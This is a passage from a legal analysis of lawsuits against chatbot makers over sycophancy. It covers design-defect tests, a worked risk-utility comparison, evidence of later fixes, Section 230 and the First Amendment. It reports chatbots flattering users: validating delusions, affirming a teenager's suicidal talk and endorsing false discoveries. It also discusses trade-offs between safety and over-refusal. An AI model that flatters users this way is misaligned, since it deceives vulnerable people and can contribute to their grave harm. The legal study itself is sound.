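The failure-to-warn claim is much stronger for children than for adults, because parents might have acted on a warning. In an experiment by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, a banner did little for adults already talking to a sycophantic chatbot. But Adam's parents did not know what he was discussing, and a clear notice that the product could foster dependence in teenagers might have led them to supervise him or cancel the account. K.G.M.'s mother gave similar testimony about social media, and the jury in that case found a negligent failure to warn.

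A warning may not be enough to satisfy a company's duties. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a company that can reasonably remove a danger from the design should do so, even if it could have warned people about it. Courts also distinguish between warning users about a product and warning other people about a dangerous user. The Florida State University shooting case involves the second kind of warning.

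### Weighing the risks against the benefits

When a failure lies outside ordinary experience, the plaintiff needs the risk-utility test. California juries applying it consider the severity and likelihood of the potential harm, whether a safer design was feasible at the time, what that design would have cost, and what disadvantages it would have had, including any loss of usefulness to consumers.

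In most lawsuits the plaintiff has to prove everything, but under *Barker*, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court reasoned that the manufacturer has the technical evidence. That reasoning is stronger for a chatbot than for the loader in *Barker*, because only OpenAI has the conversations, the training records and the results of its tests on live users.

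The Restatement keeps the burden on the plaintiff, who must ordinarily show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and that leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe." Consumer expectations are only one factor. Iowa's courts follow this approach, and a Texas statute requires proof of a safer alternative design. Florida's Supreme Court rejected the Restatement's approach in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) and kept the consumer-expectation test.

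*Barker* also lets jurors use hindsight to find a design excessively dangerous, even if the company could not have known about the danger when it sold the product. The Restatement counts only foreseeable risks, which would matter in a case like Adam's because he died before OpenAI published its accounts of sycophancy.

These differences could arise even within the California proceeding. Soelberg lived in Connecticut, Brooks lives in Canada, and one of the newest suits concerns a 15-year-old in Lebanon. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) treats the suit by Zane Shamblin's parents as a guide to the plaintiffs' product theories, and Shamblin was 23 and lived in Texas. California courts sometimes apply the law of the place where an injury happened, so the judge may have to decide which jurisdiction's test governs each claim.

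### What would the safer design be?

An injured driver can have an engineer show the court a stronger bracket. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) suggests that a language model may not fit this kind of proof, because no specific programming produces a specific answer. It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2025 that developers do not know precisely why a model chooses some words over others. This is a real difficulty, but a plaintiff doesn't have to explain each word. She can compare two versions of a model on the same thousand conversations and show that one confirms delusions less often. Drug makers use similar comparisons to prove that medicines work, sometimes without knowing why they do.

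An earlier version of the model is the simplest alternative design, because the company has already built it. But it does not help Adam's parents much, because when OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update in April 2025, it restored the version of GPT-4o that Adam had been using. They have a better comparison in the 2022 refusal rule, which OpenAI had applied for almost two years. OpenAI would reply that a flat "I can't answer that" could leave a desperate person feeling rejected. Its suicide-prevention critics wanted a middle option. In September 2025, a group of clinicians proposed that ChatGPT respond to any suicidal statement by explaining that it is not human and directing the user to a trusted person or a crisis line.

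Changing what training rewards would address sycophancy more directly. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty on agreeable answers that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic while changing the model as little as possible otherwise. A company could also reduce or remove the reward for user approval, or have graders penalize replies that confirm false beliefs. Unless discovery reveals that OpenAI had already tried such a change, an expert would have to train a model with it to show that it works at the scale of ChatGPT, which is expensive.

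A company could also end or redirect conversations that have gone on too long. OpenAI's admission about long conversations supports this design, as does a test result cited by Edelson PC. GPT-4o responded safely every time to single questions about self-harm instructions, but its score fell to 73.5 percent over several rounds of conversation. Cutting off a user in crisis can also be dangerous, however. When Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end abusive conversations in 2025, it instructed them not to use it when someone might be at imminent risk of self-harm. Suggesting a break, starting a new conversation without the earlier messages, or switching to a more cautious model would be easier to defend than ending the conversation.

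All of these depend on noticing that something is wrong. According to Edelson PC, OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, yet nothing stopped the conversations. This is strong evidence of feasibility. But the same software gave his final photograph, which showed his preparations, a self-harm score of zero, so automated detection also failed when it mattered most. A system that considered the whole history would not have needed the photograph. OpenAI could object that novelists, nurses and grieving relatives also trigger such flags, but it knows how many of these false alarms occur, and in California it would have to prove that there were too many.

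Paranoia is harder to detect than talk of suicide, because some people who say they are being watched are right. The safer design for Soelberg would have been a model that did not confirm the plot he suspected, even if it could not tell that he was delusional.

### How far companies can reduce sycophancy, and at what cost

Several results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that large reductions are feasible. When OpenAI announced that GPT-5 was less sycophantic, it acknowledged that such cuts can reduce users' satisfaction but said it had made other gains at the same time. In October 2025 it reported that clinicians had compared a further update with GPT-4o on difficult conversations. The updated model gave 39 percent fewer undesirable answers in conversations about psychosis and mania, and 52 percent fewer about suicide and self-harm. A plaintiff would argue from these figures that GPT-4o was needlessly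 dangerous. OpenAI would say that they reflect progress in a young technology, and that a design from October 2025 was not available to Adam in April.

Many users complained that GPT-5 was cold and asked for GPT-4o back, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. The company also made GPT-5 warmer, and said that internal tests found no increase in sycophancy. In a risk-utility case, OpenAI would probably begin its defense with those complaints, since they are unusually direct evidence that people valued the old design. But they don't show whether people missed only GPT-4o's friendliness or also its readiness to agree with delusions.

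In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, a prompt kept GPT-6 Astra both warm and accurate, which suggests that companies can make a model warm without making it less accurate. A company that could have added a few sentences to its system prompt would struggle to argue that the safer design was too costly. However, the study tested 2026 models, and older ones may not have followed the instruction as well.

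Making a chatbot safer may cause fewer needless refusals than companies fear. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 refused fewer than one in a thousand harmless requests related to suicide and self-harm. In longer test conversations on the same subject, it responded appropriately 86 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for an earlier model. But Anthropic also reported that when Opus 4.5 took over real conversations in which an older model had already been sycophantic, it changed course only 10 percent of the time. Better training may therefore do little for someone who is already weeks into a conversation, which strengthens the case for interrupting long ones.

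Nearly all of these tests measure a model's replies rather than injuries to users. Halving the number of bad replies may not halve the number of deaths, particularly if the most vulnerable users keep asking until they get the answer they want.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a company with 100 million users can choose between two versions of its chatbot. Version B is less agreeable than Version A and gives each user 20 more cold or overcautious replies a year. Users would pay 25 cents to avoid each one, for a total loss of $500 million. Training and testing B costs another $50 million. Suppose A's validation causes 200 deaths or other grave injuries a year, B's causes 50, and a jury would value preventing each injury at $10 million. These figures are illustrative. Choosing B would prevent $1.5 billion in harm at a cost of $550 million, so A is defective.

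The table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

| Illustrative assumption | Harm B prevents | Cost of B | Is A defective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $1.5 billion | $550 million | Yes |
| Training and testing cost twice as much | $1.5 billion | $600 million | Yes |
| Validation causes a tenth as many injuries | $150 million | $550 million | No |
| A tenth as many injuries, and B is as warm as A | $150 million | $50 million | Yes |

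The result depends mainly on how many grave injuries validation causes, and hardly at all on the engineering cost. Nobody outside the companies can estimate the number of injuries to within a factor of ten. B must prevent at least 55 injuries a year to be worth its cost if it has to be colder, but only five if it can be just as warm. Research on warm but honest models could therefore matter almost as much to these lawsuits as research on psychosis.

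The burden of proof decides the case when the evidence can't distinguish the first row from the third. In California, a plaintiff who has shown that the design caused her own injury would win, because the company could not prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Under the Restatement, she would lose on the same evidence because the burden of proof is hers.

Jurors seldom weigh costs and benefits this explicitly, and a company that has done so may find its calculation used against it. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld punitive damages partly because Ford had weighed the cost of a safer fuel system for the Pinto against the deaths and injuries it would prevent. A chatbot maker whose files showed that it kept a sycophantic model because users stayed longer would be in a similar position.

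### Can plaintiffs use a later fix as evidence?

Courts generally do not let a plaintiff use a repair made after an accident to prove that the defendant was careless, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. California does not apply this rule to strict liability claims. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the maker of an off-road vehicle had replaced its aluminum gearbox with an iron one after a crash. The California Supreme Court held that the jury could hear about the change. It reasoned that a mass manufacturer was unlikely to risk many more lawsuits by continuing to sell a dangerous product just to keep such evidence out of one trial.

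Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence is stricter. It bars later measures as proof of a defective design or a need for a warning, as well as of negligence. Plaintiffs may still use them for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible if the company denies it. The estates of Soelberg and his mother could therefore face different rules about the same evidence. In state court, First County Bank could point to the less sycophantic GPT-5, which OpenAI launched two days after the killing, as evidence of a defect in GPT-4o. In federal court, Lyons could use the launch only if OpenAI disputed feasibility or raised another issue that made it admissible.

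The GPT-4o rollback matters differently in each case. It came 17 days after Adam's death, so under *Ault* a California jury could hear about it on the strict liability counts but not as proof of negligence. It would show that OpenAI could change the model's behavior within days, but not that the version Adam used was defective, because OpenAI restored that version. For Soelberg and his mother, the rollback came more than three months before the injury, so neither rule would exclude it. Their estates could use it to show that OpenAI knew by then that sycophancy was dangerous and kept GPT-4o on the market anyway.

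Adam's parents have better evidence in OpenAI's other changes, including the parental controls it introduced after they sued. But they dismiss those controls as superficial and complain that OpenAI never restored the refusal rule. Their criticism makes the controls harder to use at trial, because useless controls are poor evidence of a safer design. If the controls would have alerted Adam's parents, however, OpenAI deserves some credit for adding them. A lawyer can argue that the controls were feasible, late and still inadequate, but would have to choose which point to press hardest.

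## Does Section 230 protect what a chatbot says?

A plaintiff can prove that a chatbot is defective and still lose if federal law bars the claim. The law technology companies have invoked most often is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996 so that online services would not be liable for everything their users post. Users don't write a chatbot's replies, at least not in the ordinary sense, so the defense depends on who counts as the author.

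### What the statute covers

Congress passed Section 230 in response to two New York defamation lawsuits, which the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court recounts in *Commonwealth vs. Meta Platforms, Inc., & another* (2026). In 1991 a federal judge ruled for CompuServe over a newsletter in its online library, because CompuServe did not edit the newsletter and had no reason to know it was defamatory. In 1995 a state judge held that Prodigy was the publisher of a user's post on its bulletin board, because Prodigy removed some offensive messages. A service could therefore reduce its legal risk by moderating nothing.

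Section 230 removed that incentive. Under its main provision, nobody may treat an online service as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider." To get this protection, a company must show that it runs an interactive computer service (almost any website or app that connects many people to a server counts), that the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information, and that someone else provided that information.

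Plaintiffs cannot avoid Section 230 just by relabeling a claim, so calling sycophancy a design defect would not be enough by itself. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected a claim that a dating app's matching of children with adults was a design defect, reasoning that messages from other users had caused the harm.

ChatGPT is clearly an interactive computer service, and a suit over a flattering answer treats OpenAI as the speaker of that answer. The dispute is therefore about who provided the information. Section 230 defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information." Two parties can be responsible for the same text, and a company that helped create it loses protection for it.

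Almost every website shapes what its users write, so courts ask whether the company materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a roommate-matching site made users state their sex and whether they had children, among other things, by choosing from answers the site had written. A federal appeals court held that the site had helped develop the allegedly discriminatory profiles, but that it was still immune for what users wrote in an open comment box. In *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016), the same court held that Yelp was immune because its star ratings only combined reviewers' scores.

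### Who writes a chatbot's answer?

The usual view is that Section 230 does not protect what a chatbot says, because the company's own system creates it. Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230 with Ron Wyden, said in 2023 that it would not be a defense when ChatGPT creates illegal content. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested much the same during a Supreme Court argument that year. In an interview for *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation* (Nolan, 2025), the law professor Chinmayi Sharma distinguishes extracting text from generating it. A program that pulls quotations from websites works like a search engine, but a chatbot writes a new reply for each user.

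Companies have a serious counterargument, described in Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*, that a chatbot only "remixes" information from its training data. A language model learns from text that other people wrote, and it produces nothing until a user types a prompt. Some court decisions support the idea that software can transform information without becoming its author. In *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019), a federal appeals court protected search engines that had turned addresses supplied by fraudulent locksmiths into pins on a map. The software treated honest and dishonest locksmiths alike, so the court considered it a neutral tool. A chatbot maker could argue that its model also applies one process to every prompt.

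The law professor Eugene Volokh answers that people also build sentences from words and patterns they have met before, and that this has never excused them from liability for defamation. A court can also trace a pin on a map to an address that a locksmith supplied, but it can't trace ChatGPT's reply about whether one man's neighbor was signaling to him with a porch light to a similar source, because nobody in the training data had written about that. Sycophantic replies about a user's own life almost always contain something that did not exist before the chatbot wrote it.

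Training on approval also makes the process less neutral. A reward signal based on users' ratings doesn't favor any political party or particular theory, but it can favor agreement over correction, and the plaintiff is suing over that agreement. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, Crowell & Moring's August 2026 guide for technology companies, advises those that want to preserve a Section 230 defense to avoid prompts and default settings that steer an AI tool's output according to its content.

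### When the chatbot returns the user's own belief

A company has a better Section 230 argument when its chatbot agrees with a user than when it invents a fact. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the defamation case about a radio host, the journalist had not told ChatGPT that anyone had accused the host of embezzlement. The man with the porch light brought his delusion to the conversation. The company could argue that he provided the information and the chatbot only repeated it.

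A chatbot's maker could cite *Jones v. Dirty World* (2014), in which a high school teacher sued a gossip site over anonymous posts about her. The site's operator had chosen which posts to publish and added his own comments. A federal appeals court held that selecting and endorsing the posts did not make him their author. The chatbot's maker could argue by analogy that a chatbot that tells a user he is right has not created the user's belief.

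But the court also said that the operator was responsible for what he had written himself. The operator won because the teacher had not claimed that his own comments defamed her. A plaintiff in a sycophancy case does complain about what the defendant added. The man using the chatbot already knew what he believed, but the chatbot added an apparently independent opinion that the pattern was too regular to be chance. On that view, the endorsement is new information written by the company's software.

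Elaboration is an easier case because, even if the man suspected first that his sister was working with the neighbor, any supporting reasons came from the chatbot. Florida alleges that ChatGPT did something similar when it assured Allan Brooks that his mathematical discovery was real.

The evidence on this issue overlaps with the evidence on causation. If a chatbot's replies added nothing to what a user typed, the user would have trouble proving that they made him worse. A plaintiff who uses the transcript to persuade a jury that the replies did harm will usually have shown what the replies added.

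The company's claim to immunity gets stronger as the user takes more control of the words. If he writes a manifesto and asks the chatbot only to correct the spelling, the ideas remain his. The internet-law scholar Jess Miers told Reason that it is hard to justify liability when a company has built reasonable safeguards and the user deliberately gets around them. That may be a good reason to limit liability, but it does not show that the user wrote the reply. Goldman has suggested that the law might come to treat the model and its user as "co-creators." Under the present definition, the company would still lose its immunity, because partial responsibility for creating the information is enough.

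A companion service has a somewhat better argument if one customer wrote a character's description and another talked to the character, because the description plainly came from someone other than the company. But the description only guides the model, which composes each line of dialogue.

The hardest case is a chatbot that flatters users through its choice of what to show them, like the truthful but sycophantic one that Chandra and colleagues simulated. Many chatbots now search the web and quote what they find. Suppose a user is worried about vaccines, and a chatbot shows them only frightening articles, word for word and without comment. Other people provided every sentence, so the sycophancy is entirely in the choice of articles. Whether Section 230 protects that choice depends on how courts treat the design of a service that distributes other people's content.

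### From a speed filter to a recommendation algorithm

Plaintiffs in suits over design cite *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) more often than any other decision. Snapchat had a filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo or video, and some young people believed the app would reward them for going faster than 100 miles an hour. Parents sued after their sons died in a high-speed crash. The filter was dangerous whether or not anyone published the picture, and a federal appeals court let the parents' negligence claim proceed because Snap could have built a safer product without changing anything its users posted.

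A plaintiff suing over a chatbot can adapt *Lemmon*. Making ChatGPT less sycophantic would change content, but that content is OpenAI's output, not its users' messages. *Lemmon* is less useful against the chatbot that selects frightening articles, because the danger there comes from what other people wrote.

*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) is more helpful on the question of selecting content. TikTok's algorithm recommended a "Blackout Challenge" video to a ten-year-old girl, who died after trying the challenge. Another federal appeals court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not protect it. By that reasoning, an answer composed by a company's chatbot must also be the company's own speech.

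Other courts have refused to follow *Anderson*. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) contrasts it with *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), brought by the daughter of a man killed in the Charleston church shooting, and *Patterson v. Meta* (2025), which arose from the Buffalo supermarket shooting. The plaintiffs in both cases blamed algorithms for recommending racist material to the killers, but both courts applied Section 230. Those courts would probably give the same protection to a chatbot that passes on carefully chosen articles.

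### *Commonwealth v. Meta*

The Massachusetts decision of April 10, 2026, set the limits of Section 230 differently. The state alleged that Instagram's design made young people use it compulsively. It objected to about 40 kinds of notification switched on by default, endless scrolling, posts that disappear after a day, and unpredictable rewards. It also alleged that Meta added a delay when users refreshed their feeds, which heightened their anticipation as a slot machine does. These allegations had not been proven when Meta asked the court to dismiss the case under Section 230.

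Meta argued that a claim treats a company as a publisher whenever it concerns publishing decisions, including how, when and to whom to show a post. The state relied on the older law of defamation, under which a publisher is someone held responsible for the content it spreads. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court found some support for both readings in the statute's text. It chose the state's reading after considering Congress's purpose, which was to protect intermediaries from liability for other people's harmful messages.

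Under this reading, a claim treats a company as a publisher only if it seeks to hold the company liable for spreading information and the liability rests on what the information says. The claim about Instagram's features met only the first condition. It was "indifferent as to the content published," because the features allegedly kept teenagers scrolling regardless of what the posts contained. Meta objected that nobody could become addicted to an empty feed. The court answered that a feature's need for some content to work does not mean the content causes the feature's harm.

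The deception claims were simpler because the state alleged that Meta had lied about Instagram's safety in its own statements. The same reasoning would apply to a suit over OpenAI's advertisements for ChatGPT.

The judges did not decide whether a plaintiff can avoid Section 230 simply by pleading a design defect. They distinguished *Lemmon* because Instagram's features, unlike Snapchat's speed filter, are tools for publishing. They did not consider a duty to warn, since the state said it was not claiming one. They also did not address Meta's First Amendment defense or decide whether Instagram had harmed anyone.

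The opinion helps a sycophancy claim less than it first appears, because a claim about excessive validation depends on the content of what the chatbot told the user. The plaintiff would have to argue instead that the chatbot's output fails Section 230's separate requirement that someone else provided the information. On that requirement, the court repeated the established rule that a service remains liable for its own speech, and added in a footnote that Meta appeared to be the provider of at least Instagram's notifications. If Meta is the provider of an automatic message that someone liked your photo, OpenAI should also be the provider of a paragraph of encouragement from ChatGPT.

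The reasoning about scrolling would still help a plaintiff challenge other parts of a chatbot's design, such as a memory feature or the lack of a limit on session length, because those challenges could be made without relying on particular replies. The claim about selected articles would be less likely to succeed, because the harm would come from what the articles said.

### Criticism of the ruling, and some replies

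Goldman, a longtime defender of Section 230, attacked the decision in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* (Goldman, 2026). He complained that the court analyzed the word "publisher" at length but ignored "speaker," which appears two words later. He also rejected the court's distinction between what a company publishes and how it presents the material. To Goldman, a newspaper editor who decides to run a story and put it on the front page is making one publishing decision. He argued that if plaintiffs can sue over presentation alone, they will frame every complaint that way and the statute will have no force.

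The omission of "speaker" probably made no difference in the Instagram case, because a suit over endless scrolling does not attribute the words of any post to Meta. The omission would matter more in a chatbot case, where the plaintiff wants to treat the company as the speaker.

The newspaper comparison shows that layout is part of publishing, but Section 230 does not protect everything a publisher does. Before 1996, a newspaper was liable for a libel because of what the story said, whichever page it was on. The court also accepted that Section 230 bars claims over harm caused by users' messages, however a lawyer labels the claim. It read earlier decisions about Hamas propaganda on Facebook and a heroin sale arranged through a website as cases of this kind.

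Goldman's better point is that it may be hard to tell at trial whether a teenager kept scrolling because of the feature or because she liked the videos. In *Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court Recognizes Section 230 Is No Bar* (2026), EPIC welcomed the result but regretted that the court had not adopted a test from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court in San Francisco. Under that test, courts consider what legal duty the plaintiff is invoking and whether the company would have to monitor users' content to fulfill it. A duty to train a chatbot differently would pass fairly easily, because OpenAI could fulfill it by changing its own model.

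### The appeals of 2026

In June, Meta again asked the trial judge to dismiss the Massachusetts case, this time partly on First Amendment grounds, according to Law360's *Meta Tries Again To End Mass. Instagram Addiction Case*. It also petitioned the US Supreme Court, serving the petition on August 7. Meta's position, as summarized in MLex's *Meta seeks US Supreme Court ruling on Section 230, addictive algorithms* (2026), is that the state wants to hold it accountable for third-party content.

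Meta filed a similar petition against Nevada, whose highest court had taken much the same view of Section 230 in a 2025 case against TikTok. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Meta counts eight appellate courts on its side and four on the other. Meta has a stake in that count, but the courts do disagree, which is a common reason for the Supreme Court to take a case. Goldman doubted that it would take this one. Massachusetts and Nevada joined Meta's national settlement in August, which could end both suits before the justices decide anything.

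A Supreme Court victory for Meta would not necessarily protect chatbots. Meta's petition against Nevada concerns whether Section 230 shields decisions about how to publish third-party content. The justices could rule that it does and still hold OpenAI responsible for text its own model wrote.

Courts also disagree about when a company can appeal a ruling that rejects its Section 230 defense. The Massachusetts court held that Section 230 protects companies from being sued at all, so a company can appeal immediately. On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit disagreed in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Nguyen, 2026), holding that the statute is a defense to liability. It dismissed the early appeals by Meta and TikTok without deciding what the defense covers. The digital rights group EFF called the result absurd, citing the statute's text that "no cause of action may be brought"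 under an inconsistent state law.

The Ninth Circuit's rule affects the federal suit by Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate, which is before a judge in San Francisco. If OpenAI raises Section 230 and the judge rejects that defense, the company will generally have to go through discovery and a trial before it can appeal on that ground. The estate would see OpenAI's records on sycophancy before an appeals court decided whether the immunity applied.

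### What chatbot makers have argued

The companies have rarely used the defense. Character Technologies did not raise it in *Garcia*, according to what a researcher who worked on the case told Nolan. OpenAI did not rely on it in *Walters*, where it won under ordinary defamation law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests the reason is tactical, since a company that can win another way has little to gain by risking a ruling that Section 230 does not cover its product.

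In *Raine*, by contrast, OpenAI listed Section 230 among its defenses when it answered the complaint in November 2025. Semafor had described the use of Section 230 as the big question for OpenAI when Adam's parents sued that August. Listing a defense takes little effort and keeps it available for later, so it does not mean that OpenAI expects to win on it. The judge who coordinated the California cases in February 2026 did not rule on the defense.

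No court has squarely decided whether Section 230 protects an answer a chatbot composed. In August 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring still called the treatment of generative AI output an issue of first impression. The closest rulings concern advertising tools. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), Australian businessman Andrew Forrest sued over fraudulent Facebook ads that used his likeness. A federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case because Meta's software might have contributed to the ads' content. In March 2026, a judge on the same court took a similar approach in *Bouck v. Meta*, which also involved generative advertising tools. Neither judge set a fixed rule, and both treated the extent of Meta's contribution as a question of fact.

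The same federal court ruled for the company in *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), holding that a platform does not lose its immunity by using AI to moderate users' posts. That ruling is consistent with *Forrest*, because removing a post adds nothing to it. A chatbot maker's position is closer to Meta's in *Forrest*, and weaker in one respect, because the fraudsters there supplied their own advertisements, while a ChatGPT user may type one anxious sentence and receive several paragraphs.

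These trial court rulings on the pleadings do not bind the state judge handling the coordinated suits against OpenAI. That judge must give more weight to *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), a published decision of a California appeals court. A woman alleged that Facebook's software had kept insurance ads from her because of her age and sex. The court held that Section 230 did not bar her claim, partly because Facebook's own algorithms had allegedly produced the discrimination. Adam Raine's parents can argue that OpenAI's own software likewise produced each response affirming what their son had written.

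## Does the First Amendment protect a chatbot's validation?

A plaintiff can defeat a Section 230 defense by showing that OpenAI's own software composed ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI can then answer that the replies are its own speech. The First Amendment limits private lawsuits over speech as well as government punishment of it, because a court that awards damages is using the state's power. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), for example, the Supreme Court refused to restore a jury award to a father after a church picketed near his son's military funeral.

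### Is a chatbot's output speech, and whose?

In January 2025, Character Technologies moved to dismiss Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's suicide. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* calls this the first motion to dismiss in any of the chatbot suits. The company argued that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims because its users had a right to receive what the chatbots told them. Because this argument relied on users' rights, the company did not have to claim the chatbots' words as its own.

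Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida accepted only part of this argument. She let the company assert its users' rights, comparing it to a beer seller who had challenged a law on behalf of young male customers. But she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage." According to Courthouse News, she wrote that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech." The company had listed other protected media without showing how a chatbot resembles them.

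Conway left the company free to raise its First Amendment defense again, but the case settled before it did. Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project therefore overstated the ruling when they announced that the outputs were not protected because they lacked human intention. The free-speech group FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argued that the outputs were protected. The Center for Democracy & Technology and Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) also supported an immediate appeal, which the court refused to allow.

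Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). The majority said a social media company expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts according to its own standards. Barrett doubted that this was true of every algorithm. She suggested that perhaps no human makes an expressive choice when software simply shows each user whatever they seem likely to enjoy, or when an AI system decides which posts are hateful.

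The American Enterprise Institute's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that Conway misused Barrett's concurrence, which discussed software that sorts other people's posts, whereas a chatbot's reply consists of sentences that a reader understands. That is a good objection for chatbots in general, but Barrett's doubt fits sycophancy rather well, because training on thumbs-up ratings pushes a model toward what each user wants to hear, whether or not the company believes it. OpenAI could hardly defend the April 2025 update as its considered message after describing the release as "the wrong call." It would have a better claim to a manner of speaking it had chosen deliberately, much as a novelist has a claim to a character's voice.

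Scholars are divided too. The law professor Peter Salib argued in 2024 that a model able to say almost anything does not communicate its makers' ideas. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that the Constitution protects AI output, largely because of the rights of people who read it and use it in their own work. *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) supports their argument. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the post office to hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it. The Court relied on the recipients' rights, so it did not matter whether the foreign publishers had any.

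Goldman pointed out that a company's role becomes unclear if it relies on its users' rights without claiming to be the publisher. In a sycophancy case, the company would also be relying on the rights of users who enjoy affirmation to defend itself against a user it allegedly injured. Courts might accept that, since one unhappy reader can't decide what everyone else may read. But a right to receive speech is a weak argument for flattering someone who asked for an honest assessment.

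In *Walters*, the defamation suit over ChatGPT's false claim that a radio host had embezzled money, the judge treated the output like any publisher's speech. *The Listener's First Amendment* notes that she ruled for OpenAI partly because the host, a public figure, could not show actual malice, meaning that the company knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. The First Amendment requires public figures to prove this. One trial court has therefore given a chatbot maker constitutional protection that another withheld, and neither ruling binds other courts.

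Appeals courts will probably treat most chatbot output as speech, at least to protect readers' interest in receiving it. Otherwise a state could forbid chatbots to criticize its governor. That would not decide the sycophancy cases, though, because the law allows many restrictions on speech.

### Suits over songs, films and games

Character Technologies also argued that courts have consistently dismissed tort claims over harmful media, including media that allegedly led a minor to suicide. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?* agrees that the precedents are numerous. *Winter*, the mushroom-guide case, is among the best known, and *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) begins with it. Claims over music have also failed. In 1997, a federal judge in Texas rejected a suit against Tupac Shakur and his record companies over the killing of a state trooper by a man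 who had been listening to Shakur's album.

These courts usually asked whether the work amounted to incitement, which is speech intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* predicts that most tort claims against chatbot makers would fail this test if chatbot output is protected. Excessive validation rarely meets the definition, because a company that trains a model on approval does not intend a killing, harm that follows six weeks of agreement is not imminent, and suicide is generally not a crime.

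A California decision leaves more room for liability. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), the parents of a 19-year-old sued Ozzy Osbourne and his record company over songs their son had played before he shot himself. The appeals court ruled against them, but it distinguished *Weirum*, the case of the radio station whose contest led to a fatal crash. The station had urged listeners to act during a live broadcast, whereas Osbourne had recorded his songs years earlier and had no live exchange with any particular listener. The San Francisco judge handling the coordinated suits against OpenAI would ordinarily have to follow *McCollum*. But a chatbot does have a live exchange with its user, so Adam Raine's parents could cite this passage to show why *McCollum* does not decide their case.

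A Nevada suit over Judas Priest's music offers another analogy. Two families claimed that hidden messages in a song had driven two young men to shoot themselves. The trial judge reasoned that the First Amendment did not protect subliminal messages, because a listener who can't perceive a message can't choose whether to hear it. He ruled for the band in 1990 after a trial, finding that the families had not proved their case. A plaintiff could argue that users similarly fail to notice when a model slants its answer to please them. But users can read the whole answer, so the analogy applies only to the hidden reason for it.

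Companies will answer that interactivity does not reduce protection. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. It reasoned that a player's control over the story differed only in degree from that of readers of older books that let them choose the plot. That reasoning is less persuasive for a chatbot that responds to a user's account of his own life. Henson finds that courts have become less willing to dismiss suits over algorithms early on free-speech grounds, though many of those suits concern features other than the wording of an answer.

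### When the defect is in the words

A rule is content-based if it depends on the subject or message of the speech. It is also viewpoint-based if it favors one opinion over another. Courts are much more suspicious of both kinds of rules than of rules that apply regardless of what anyone says.

The claims about endless scrolling in *Commonwealth v. Meta* don't depend on what the posts say, so a jury wouldn't need to read them to find that the scrolling never ends. Washington Legal Foundation's *Massachusetts v. Meta* (2026) describes the ruling as a setback for the group, which had argued that even those claims punished the publication of speech. Unlike with the scrolling claims, a jury couldn't find that a chatbot agreed too much without reading the conversation and deciding how much agreement the user deserved.

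A rule is not always content-based just because enforcing it requires reading the words. In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), the Supreme Court held that a city's stricter rule for signs advertising things located elsewhere was content-neutral. An inspector had to read each sign, but only the location mattered. A plaintiff could make a similar argument from the test that submits one restaurant plan a thousand times. A requirement that the rating stay the same whether or not the user says he loves the plan would apply to every subject and allow any rating.

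The argument is plausible for that test but weak for a wrongful death suit, where the jury would judge particular sentences. Even in the test, the plaintiff objects to the chatbot's agreement, which is much closer to a message than a sign's location. Most courts would probably call a claim about excessive validation content-based.

It is harder to say whether a rule against flattery is viewpoint-based. The rule would protect socialists and libertarians alike from a chatbot that echoed them. But in *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on registering disparaging trademarks, even though the ban covered insults to every group. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that giving offense is a viewpoint, and a chatbot maker could argue that giving comfort is one too.

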